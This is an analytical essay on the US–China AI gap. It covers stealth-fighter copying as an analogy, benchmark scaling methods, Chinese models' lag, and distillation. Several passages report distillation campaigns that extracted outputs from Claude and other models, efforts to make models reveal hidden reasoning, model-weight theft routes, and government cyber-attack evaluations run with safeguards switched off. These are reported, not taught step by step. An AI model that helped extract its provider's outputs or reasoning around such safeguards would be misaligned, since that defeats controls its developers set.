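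China had far more help in copying the F-22, which entered service in 2005. Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about fifty terabytes of data, including designs for stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, recruited engineers from Western companies and bought engines to take apart. Its own stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017 after about twenty years, roughly as long as the F-22 had taken. The J-20's shape was easier for radar to detect than the F-22's, and its engines were too weak for sustained supersonic flight without afterburners. China had spent about $22 billion on a better engine between 2010 and 2015, and a prototype exploded on the ground.

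The paper also argues that China saved little money. It puts the price of a J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and that of an F-22 at $143 million, and gives the saving as 14 to 20 percent. Those prices actually imply a saving of 16 to 30 percent, which weakens this part of the case.

A bigger problem is that Germany and China started from different places. Krupp's steel was already excellent in 1906, and Germany had a better chemical industry than Britain. China in the 1990s had only built Soviet combat aircraft designed in the 1950s and 1960s. It may have been slow because it started further behind, rather than because stealth fighters are more complex. But Japan was a leader in high technology and had American help, and its F-2 fighter was still no better than the American F-16C and cost at least twice as much. Complexity therefore probably does matter in its own right, though we can't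 tell how much from one fighter.

### Chinese aircraft since 2019

Other writers thought the article underrated followers. A reply in China-US Focus argued that backward armed forces often overtake the leader, and cited the superior design of German dreadnoughts. The Chinese air force has since changed a great deal.

In 2020 China had about 50 J-20 stealth fighters and was building about 20 a year. By 2025 it had about 300 and was building about 120 a year, according to *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* (RUSI, a British defence think tank, January 2026). *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026) reports an estimate of 500 deliveries by mid-2026. That looks high, because the 300th airframe appeared only in autumn 2025, but even 400 would be more than twice the American fleet of 185 F-22s. The United States also has hundreds of F-35s.

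RUSI finds that China's best air-to-air missiles now outrange American and European ones. In May 2025, Pakistani pilots used an export version to shoot down at least one of India's French-built Rafale fighters. China is also flight-testing the J-36, a large, tailless next-generation jet, and was still refining its design in September 2026 (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights*). RUSI concludes that the West's traditional edge in the air is "no longer guaranteed" in the Indo-Pacific.

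The engine has taken much longer to develop. China now powers the J-20 with its own WS-10 series instead of Russian engines, but it designed the stronger WS-15 to let the plane supercruise. A prototype reportedly flew with two WS-15s in 2023, but the upgraded J-20As that rehearsed for the Zhuhai air show on 4 December 2026 still had WS-10s. It remains unclear how many WS-15s are in service (Newdick, 2026, *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). Continuing trouble with the WS-15 is one explanation, though the air force may also have decided that the latest WS-10 is good enough. In November, a commentator on Chinese state television said that domestic engines already allow supersonic cruising (Li, 2026, *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded J-20A, J-20S*).

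Chinese engines also need extensive servicing after hundreds of hours of use, compared with thousands for American ones, according to 19FortyFive. This is still progress, since the engines in an earlier Chinese fighter at one point needed an overhaul every thirty hours.

Gilli and Gilli were therefore right about the engine, and they had claimed only that copying would not be quick or cheap, not that China would fail. But China became a serious rival in the air without an exact copy of the F-22, by building a somewhat worse plane in large numbers and arming it with better missiles. A leader can stay ahead in the hardest component for decades and still lose much of the military benefit.

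### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, one of two scholars who replied to the article in *Correspondence* (2019), had earlier offered a different account of how military innovations spread. His adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that to adopt an innovation, a country needs money and the ability to reorganise its armed forces.

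Nuclear weapons are expensive, but an air force can carry them without changing much about how it works, so rich and determined states tend to get them. Aircraft carriers are also expensive, and a navy has to learn an entirely new way of fighting to use them, so very few countries have mastered them. Newcomers with few habits to unlearn may adopt a cheap but disruptive innovation before the established powers do. Horowitz's example is suicide bombing, which some older militant groups never took up. His theory has critics, and Gilli and Gilli's *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015) is part of a long exchange over whether groups adopt suicide bombing because they can or because they have a tactical reason to.

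Few countries can afford to train a frontier AI model. Using one costs much less, but an army has to reorganise how it plans and gives orders to benefit from it. Under Horowitz's theory, the country with the best model may therefore not get the most military use out of it.

### Whether AI is more like the bomb or the jet engine

Like the atomic bomb, a new AI model shows everyone what is possible. When a company releases a model that can do something new, its rivals learn that the capability is worth spending money on, even if they don't know the method. They can also learn from the model's answers, which has no real equivalent in weapons. Rivals learn much less about a model that is kept secret, although spies may still report on it, as they did on the American bomb project.

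A thief could also take the whole product by copying a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, a fiftieth of the data that Chinese hackers accessed at the Pentagon. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, listed 38 ways to steal them and concluded that keeping out the most capable states would take years of work and help from governments.

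Stolen model weights would help a rival more than stolen weapon drawings. After Fuchs handed over the sketch of the bomb, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make plutonium, whereas a country with stolen weights would need only the chips to run them. But if the best models keep improving at the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the stolen model would be about 7 points behind them after six months, unless the thief improved it.

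To improve a stolen model much, the thief would need some of the kind of know-how that makes jet engines hard to copy. Large training runs depend on judgement and improvised fixes, as the first section described, and the weights contain no record of the runs that failed. The machines that make advanced chips resemble jet engines even more, because building them takes precision parts from many suppliers and decades of experience. Gilli and Gilli expect military uses of AI to be hard to copy as well, because engineers have to fit the software into complicated weapons and test the result.

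Gilli and Gilli's article quotes the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and colleagues on tacit knowledge: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." AI may be an exception. Training already stores skills that nobody has fully written down, such as recognising a face or judging a translation, in a file. If a model does a large part of its developer's research, some of the developer's know-how may be in that file too, and a thief could use the model to help develop its successor. Gilli and Gilli's 2019 claim that AI could only complement human creativity and intuition made this risk seem remote, but it is a more practical concern now that AI agents carry out research projects.

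A thief's gains would then depend on how many chips it had for running copies and experiments. A country that relied on theft would also have to keep stealing newer models. If the leader improved its security, the thief would have only an ageing model and whatever its researchers had learned from it.

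## How far Chinese AI models trail American ones

Since 2023, the best Chinese AI models have usually trailed the best American ones by four to eight months. Estimates for a single model can differ by half a year because testers choose different tasks and convert the results into numbers differently. During autumn 2026, the time lag stayed much the same, but the gap in capability probably grew.

### How testers put models on one scale

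A pupil who gets 60 percent on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80 percent on an easy exam. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of every pupil and the difficulty of every question together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats AI models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. It uses the simplest version of the theory:

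*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

Here *p* is the chance that a model solves a task, *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent when ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, and to 88 percent at two units. CAISI knows only which tasks each model solved, so it estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit those results.

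CAISI then scales the scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

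The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. As the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with ability. Models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores as new results come in, so they change slightly. GPT-5.5 Pro's score was 159.4 in the spring of 2026 and 161.7 later.

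### From 2023 to the spring of 2026

Every model that has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 is American. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The lag then seems to have shortened. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026. This is a fair guide to China's lag because the strongest open-weight models of those months came from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai, although some open-weight models come from other countries and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed.

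At the usual pace of 14 points a year, a four-month lag would mean a gap of about 5 points. The actual gap was larger because American models had just jumped ahead. Their best score stayed at about 150 from August 2025 until mid-November, then rose to 156.6 by 19 February. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6, the first American model to beat that score was only five months old, but the best American model scored 6 points higher.

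The evaluator METR rates an AI model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open-weight models about 4.4 months behind the best closed models on METR's data, which implies that the closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.

### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro

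CAISI reported on 1 May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5 from the previous August. DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months, because they showed the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. These are some of CAISI's results:

| Subject | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
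| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
| Mathematics | three competitions | 96–100% | 96–97% |

DeepSeek's model is close to GPT-5.5 in science and mathematics. It is far behind on the cyber test, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. DeepSeek's technical report has no results for these three, though the company could not have run PortBench because CAISI keeps it private.

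PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are held-out tests, whose questions are not public, so developers can't train models on them, deliberately or by accident. This may explain part of the disagreement. But the cyber test uses challenges from a university's training platform, and the gap there is just as wide, so a test's subject matters at least as much as whether its questions are secret. CAISI (2025) had found a similar pattern a few months earlier. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking almost matched GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test, with 89.3 percent against 89.8, but got 40 percent on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5 got 73.5.

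Critics can fairly object to how CAISI combines its results. It gives each of the five subjects equal weight, but cyber and abstract reasoning each have only one test, so the three tests on which DeepSeek's model does badly carry half the total weight. Giving more weight to science and mathematics would shorten the reported lag. scaling01's objection to hand-picked weights in another index applies here too. The formula also gives each model a single ability score, which poorly describes a model that is excellent at mathematics and weak at hacking. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and CAISI estimated the DeepSeek cyber score from only part of the test. CAISI is also part of the US government, and the US is one of the two competitors.

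In CAISI's favour, it committed to its tests before seeing the results and gave all the models the same tools and budgets. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty set-up. The ECI, run by a private research group, put Kimi K2.6 five months behind that same spring. Eight months may therefore be somewhat high for Chinese models in general, but two months is much too low.

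### Votes and percentages

The gap sounds much smaller in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March 2026. The figure comes from Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

On Arena's scale, as on CAISI's, a 400-point lead means tenfold odds, but here they are the odds of winning a user's vote. The top ratings were around 1,500, so the 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, which means users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage means very little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, no prediction would change, but the gap would shrink to 1.6 percent. Votes also measure something different from success at hard tasks, because many users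 ask for things both models do well and then choose by style.

Other percentages come from benchmark scores. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent, another record low.

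Such gaps tend to shrink as models improve, even when the follower isn't catching up, because no model can score more than 100 percent. Suppose the leader's ability is one unit above the follower's. On a test whose difficulty equals the follower's ability, the formula predicts 73 percent for the leader and 50 percent for the follower. If both then improve by three units, it predicts 98 and 95 percent. The gap in scores falls from 23 points to 3, although the gap in ability is still one unit.

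The gap reopens on new and harder benchmarks. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of tests. The ECI is less affected by this problem because it estimates how hard each benchmark is, but it still needs enough benchmarks that the best models find difficult.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both only weeks old, in Arena's test of building web pages. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which was a common reaction.

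scaling01 found strong support for this in coding. Kimi K3 was level with Fable 5 at writing fast, low-level code for AI chips, a skill that makes experiments in AI research cheaper. On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and none tested cyber skills, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

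A week after the launch, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and asked it to turn each into a working attack, with credit for milestones along the way. The hardest milestone was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 reached it in none of 41 attempts, while the best American models averaged 20 of 41. Overall, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent and the American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

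The two institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times for the two strongest American models.

These results are preliminary, though the difference is far too large to be chance. Zero successes in 41 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent, and Kimi K3's overall cyber rating came from this one benchmark. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what customers can get from them.

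A large gap in cyber skills need not mean a long lag, because American models could have acquired those skills recently. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports UK AISI's estimate that leading open-weight models trail by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months for Z.ai's later GLM-5.3, using a cyber version of the ECI. A country half a year behind can still have nothing comparable to the leader's best tool.

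The backward lag for Kimi K3 depended heavily on the index. On the Intelligence Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, scaling01 found Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. At the time, that index gave more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 and a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

scaling01 estimated the forward lag by projecting when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners on 7 April and which would score about 161 on the ECI. The trend for the best Chinese models reaches that score on 7 March 2027, with a range from late December to mid-June, while Moonshot's steeper trend reaches it on 23 December 2026. Counted from April, as scaling01 does, the lags are 11 months and 8.6 months. Counted from Kimi K3's launch, the wait is between five and eight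 months. That wait is longer than the backward lag because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models Kimi K3 had caught up with, and Moonshot was gaining only about 14 points a year.

### After Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

The best Chinese model of autumn 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot made by training Kimi K3 further and launched on 23 October. It ranked above Xiaomi's and DeepSeek's models on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It came closer to the top of the index than any earlier open-weight model.

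The American companies soon moved further ahead. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI scored it at 174 on the ECI, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a week later, roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the leaders on the Artificial Analysis index by 4 December. This gap can't be compared directly with the 3 points of October. Artificial Analysis had presumably switched to a harder version of its index, since EconoTimes gives Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 46 to 47 instead of 55.

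In June, *Prediction*, by the software founder Dborin (2026), extrapolated the shrinking lag of open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, 177 days behind.

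So Moonshot's lag, measured in months, did not grow between July and October. The three-month lag on Raschka's measure is, if anything, shorter than Kimi K3's lag of four to five months on the ECI, although the two measures use different tests.

Two rough estimates put Kimi K3.1 Pro 10 to 15 points below Fable 5.2 on the ECI. The first assumes that Moonshot kept to its trend after Kimi K3, which would give K3.1 Pro a score between 159 and 162, allowing for Epoch AI's re-estimates. The second uses Raschka's 93 days, which imply that the model matched an American score from the second half of July or later. That would put it at least level with Fable 5, which came out in June and scored about 160. Mozilla found the best open-weight model only 5 points behind on 1 September, so the gap in scores has probably at least doubled.

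This resembles the two-car example in the first section because the leader had sped up. The best American score rose by about 14 points between June and November, compared with about 6 if the earlier trend had continued.

The forward lag has probably lengthened too. Improving at 14 points a year, Moonshot would need about nine to thirteen months from October to reach Fable 5.2's present level, up from five to eight months for Kimi K3 in July. Moonshot may get there sooner, since Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have reached Fable 5's level about two months before the trend predicted. But it could take longer if it loses access to American chips or to the outputs of American models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) thinks much of China's apparent progress comes from those outputs.

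### Models that outsiders can't test

All these figures leave out unreleased models, which companies in both countries have. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release and three and a half months before the public got Fable 5, a model about as strong as Mythos Preview. The lag between public models understates the real lag if Chinese companies release their models sooner after training than American companies do, and overstates it if they wait longer.

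scaling01 thinks that the American companies hold back more. They spend longer on safety testing, which could add about a month, and in July they seemed to be keeping their strongest models private because of legal uncertainty over dangerous capabilities. Moonshot, by contrast, published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after launching it. But a quick release after launch doesn't show how long a company used the model internally beforehand. EconoTimes also mentions a document attributed to DeepSeek that sorts models into three tiers for release, so Chinese companies may start to keep their best models private as well.

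## Learning from a rival's models through distillation and open weights

Chinese developers train their models partly on the answers of American ones. Without this, they would probably need several times as much compute to reach the same skills. But the American advantage in compute is larger than this saving, and Chinese companies still have to do much of the training themselves. In autumn 2026, American companies made their models harder to learn from, and at least one Chinese model was delayed.

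### Ways to learn from a leader

A follower can read the leader's papers, hire its staff, download its open-weight models, train on its models' answers, or use those models to grade its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples of how fast outsiders can rebuild a method from limited public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies built reasoning models within months, some using several times less training compute. Rivals learned from the first success where to spend their effort, as they did with the atomic bomb.

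Copying a method takes time. Epoch AI roughly guesses that a company that understood a method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months for a training run. The leader keeps advancing in the meantime. Copying also doesn't replace research. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

Open weights reveal more than a paper does, because anyone can run, alter and inspect the model. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), says that many of the Chinese companies that began building large models only after DeepSeek became famous took about six months to roughly match the best open-weight models. CNAS, a Washington think tank, points out in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that open weights also multiply the effect of distillation. Once one Chinese company has learned a skill from an American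 model, others can learn it from that company's open weights.

### How distillation works

Three Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to compress several models into one, according to Quanta Magazine. A large "teacher" model gives each possible answer a probability, and a smaller "student" model learns to give the same probabilities. In the simplest version, training adjusts the student to minimise

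−Σ *pᵢ* ln *qᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the teacher's probability for answer *i* and *qᵢ* is the student's. If the teacher rates a picture 90 percent likely to be a dog and 9 percent likely to be a wolf, the student learns that dogs resemble wolves, which the bare label "dog" would not have taught it.

A company that rents access to a rival's model usually sees only the text that model writes, so the company trains its own model to predict that text. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, on the blog Interconnects, Lambert calls this synthetic data and says the 2015 distillation method isn't possible through such access. Open weights make that method possible.

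Distillation takes little compute because the teacher's developer has already done the trial and error. Models usually learn hard skills through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training reinforces whatever worked. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has to generate about 1,000 solutions to get one worth learning from, while a teacher that solves it half the time has to generate about two. If training on the teacher's solutions raises the student's success rate to one in ten, the student's own reinforcement learning then yields a hundred times as many successes from the same number of attempts.

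The teacher model can also write practice problems, remove errors from training data and grade the student model's work. Grading matters most when a simple program can't check the work. CNAS gives the example of translating a large codebase into another programming language, where only a strong model can judge whether every feature still works.

### The accusations and the replies

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from its Claude models without permission. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) added more companies and reported much larger counts. All the counts are minimums.

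| Developer | Exchanges with Claude reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |

OpenAI has made similar accusations. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. In September, OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning.

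The Chinese government calls the accusations baseless and describes American threats of sanctions as "technological bullying", according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). A memo from Fudan University (2026) describes the American campaign as an effort to keep the competitive order in AI aligned with American interests. Some Chinese engineers have been more candid. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan, as saying Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread.

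Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes a study in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. These answers suggest distillation, but they are weaker evidence than Anthropic's logs because a model could also learn them from chatbot transcripts on the public web.

Distillation almost certainly happened on a large scale, but the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much anyone learned. By Anthropic's own account, Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed the answers off as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. Z.ai mostly used Claude to clean up text it had already collected.

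From the February figures, Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an American open model that Lambert worked on, used 20 billion tokens at the stage of training where such data is most useful, so the two companies had plenty. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter, but its July total was 80 times as large.

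### How much capability distillation transfers

The clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 to teach smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI collected the scores:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
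| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger students kept most of the teacher's skill. The smallest kept little, given that random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would score 25 percent. Epoch AI estimates that distillation let the Qwen models reach their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute, and their scores on an easier mathematics test with at least hundreds of times less. Narrow, easily checked skills seem to take the least compute to transfer.

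Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed to match a model across a broad range of skills several-fold. Olmo 3, whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation explains only part of that result. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so a several-fold saving would narrow the two companies' disadvantage but not remove it.

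Anthropic goes further and claims that the rapid advances of the companies it accused depend "in significant part" on American models. It says its own experiments show that distillation produces significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it has published no figures. CNAS argues that running the campaigns would be a remarkable strategic error if they weren't worthwhile. That is true, but distillation is so cheap that a company would keep doing it even if it contributed only modestly. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) explains that the American company Zyphra also distils, because models are vastly cheaper to learn from than human experts and nearly as good.

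In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, written after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor and argues that it matters less than it used to because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. Distillation helps most when a developer moves into an unfamiliar field and needs a first set of good examples. Even then, the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

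The timing of Kimi K3 supports this. By scaling01's count, Claude Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol came out seven days before it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late for Moonshot to have trained Kimi K3 on its outputs, yet Kimi K3 matched it on some coding tests. Moonshot could have learned from older American models, but it must have made the remaining improvements itself.

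The gap between the US and China also did not shrink as the known campaigns grew. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, another Washington think tank, puts the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index at about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the catching up came before the campaigns that Anthropic has described. Distillation may still have helped China catch up, because earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed and the gap might have been wider without it. CNAS notes that measuring the effect properly would require training the same frontier model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

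### Up to the leader or past it

A follower can't get ahead by copying alone, because the model it copies has to exist first. The follower then has to collect that model's answers, train on them and release the result. If that takes at least four months, a follower that relied entirely on distillation would always trail by at least four months. At the usual pace of progress, four months is about 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but at the pace American models kept up between June and November 2026, it is about 11. The gap in capability can therefore grow even if distillation keeps the time lag steady.

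A distilled model can surpass its teacher if its developer improves it further. Lambert notes that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, in large part because of good distillation from Opus. A White House memorandum in April 2026 said that covertly distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. But American and British government testers later found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models in cyber skills, so any lead was narrow or brief.

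To go beyond the teacher, a follower needs to run reinforcement learning on its own model. Lambert explains that most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which the student model has to produce itself. The follower can get good starting examples from its rival, but it still needs chips for everything after that.

The ability to complete long research tasks is probably harder to transfer through distillation than the ability to answer questions. Suppose a teacher model gets each step of a task right 99.9 percent of the time and its student 99 percent, and one mistake ruins the result. On a ten-step problem, the teacher succeeds 99 percent of the time and the student 90 percent. On a 500-step project, the teacher succeeds 61 percent of the time and the student less than 1 percent. Real agents can notice and fix their mistakes, but a student that has mostly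 seen clean solutions gets little practice at this. Kimi K3's trouble with the 32-step network attack is consistent with this explanation, although limited compute could also have caused it.

Tests like GPQA can't show whether distillation transfers research skill. CNAS warns that results for problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve may not hold for those that take 10 million. Companies are still trying to transfer such skills, and Anthropic reports that Alibaba's distillation campaign targeted long tasks and writing fast code for AI chips.

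A follower may not need to transfer the leader's skill to its own model if it can use the leader's model directly. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help with research on model design and to build practice environments for reinforcement learning, and SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used it to launch and monitor training runs. As AI takes over more research, this kind of access could be more useful to a follower than any collection of the model's answers, because the follower can use the leader's automated researcher for as long as the access lasts.

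### The crackdown of autumn 2026

American companies have steadily hidden more of their models' reasoning, which Lambert considers the most useful thing to train on. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning. Anthropic improved its detection of distillation when it launched Fable 5 in June, and with Fable 5.1 it blocked a common way of getting the model to reveal its reasoning. Anthropic also asks customers who seem suspicious to prove their identity.

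Safeguards against distillation appear to have slowed at least two Chinese developers, Z.ai and Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times, says that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, that month. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards and expected new American limits on renting chips abroad to push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Citing the same report, Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

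One late model is weak evidence that the safeguards cause delays. The explanation comes from one anonymous person, who said the safeguards were only part of the cause. The story also appeared before November was over. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's previous releases, and a company attempting such a jump could easily miss its release date anyway. The limits on rented chips took effect on 19 November, a week before the report, so any later delay will have at least two possible causes. The defences also tightened over several months, so there is no clear date from which to measure their effect.

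The delay is also weak evidence about China as a whole. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, so setbacks at one or two wouldn't remove the country from the frontier. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October despite the safeguards, though it built that model on Kimi K3, which it finished before most of the safeguards were in place. Z.ai itself released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times its size.

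The report does count against the view that distillation hardly matters, because better safeguards could not have slowed anyone down if distillation contributed nothing. Moonshot's reaction is more informative than Z.ai's missed date. Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's latest models, which suggests that it valued the data and could find a substitute. By Anthropic's account, Z.ai had done much the same earlier in the year, when it gave up on distilling Fable's cyber skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. The effect of a crackdown by two companies therefore depends on how well the next-best model on the market is defended.

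Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cut-off would be "a temporary setback", worst for independent developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai and milder for large technology companies with their own data. The coming year could test this. If the safeguards are the main constraint, the independents should fall behind ByteDance and Alibaba, especially in new fields where they have few examples. A shortage of rented chips would instead slow progress in every field.

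### Learning in the other direction

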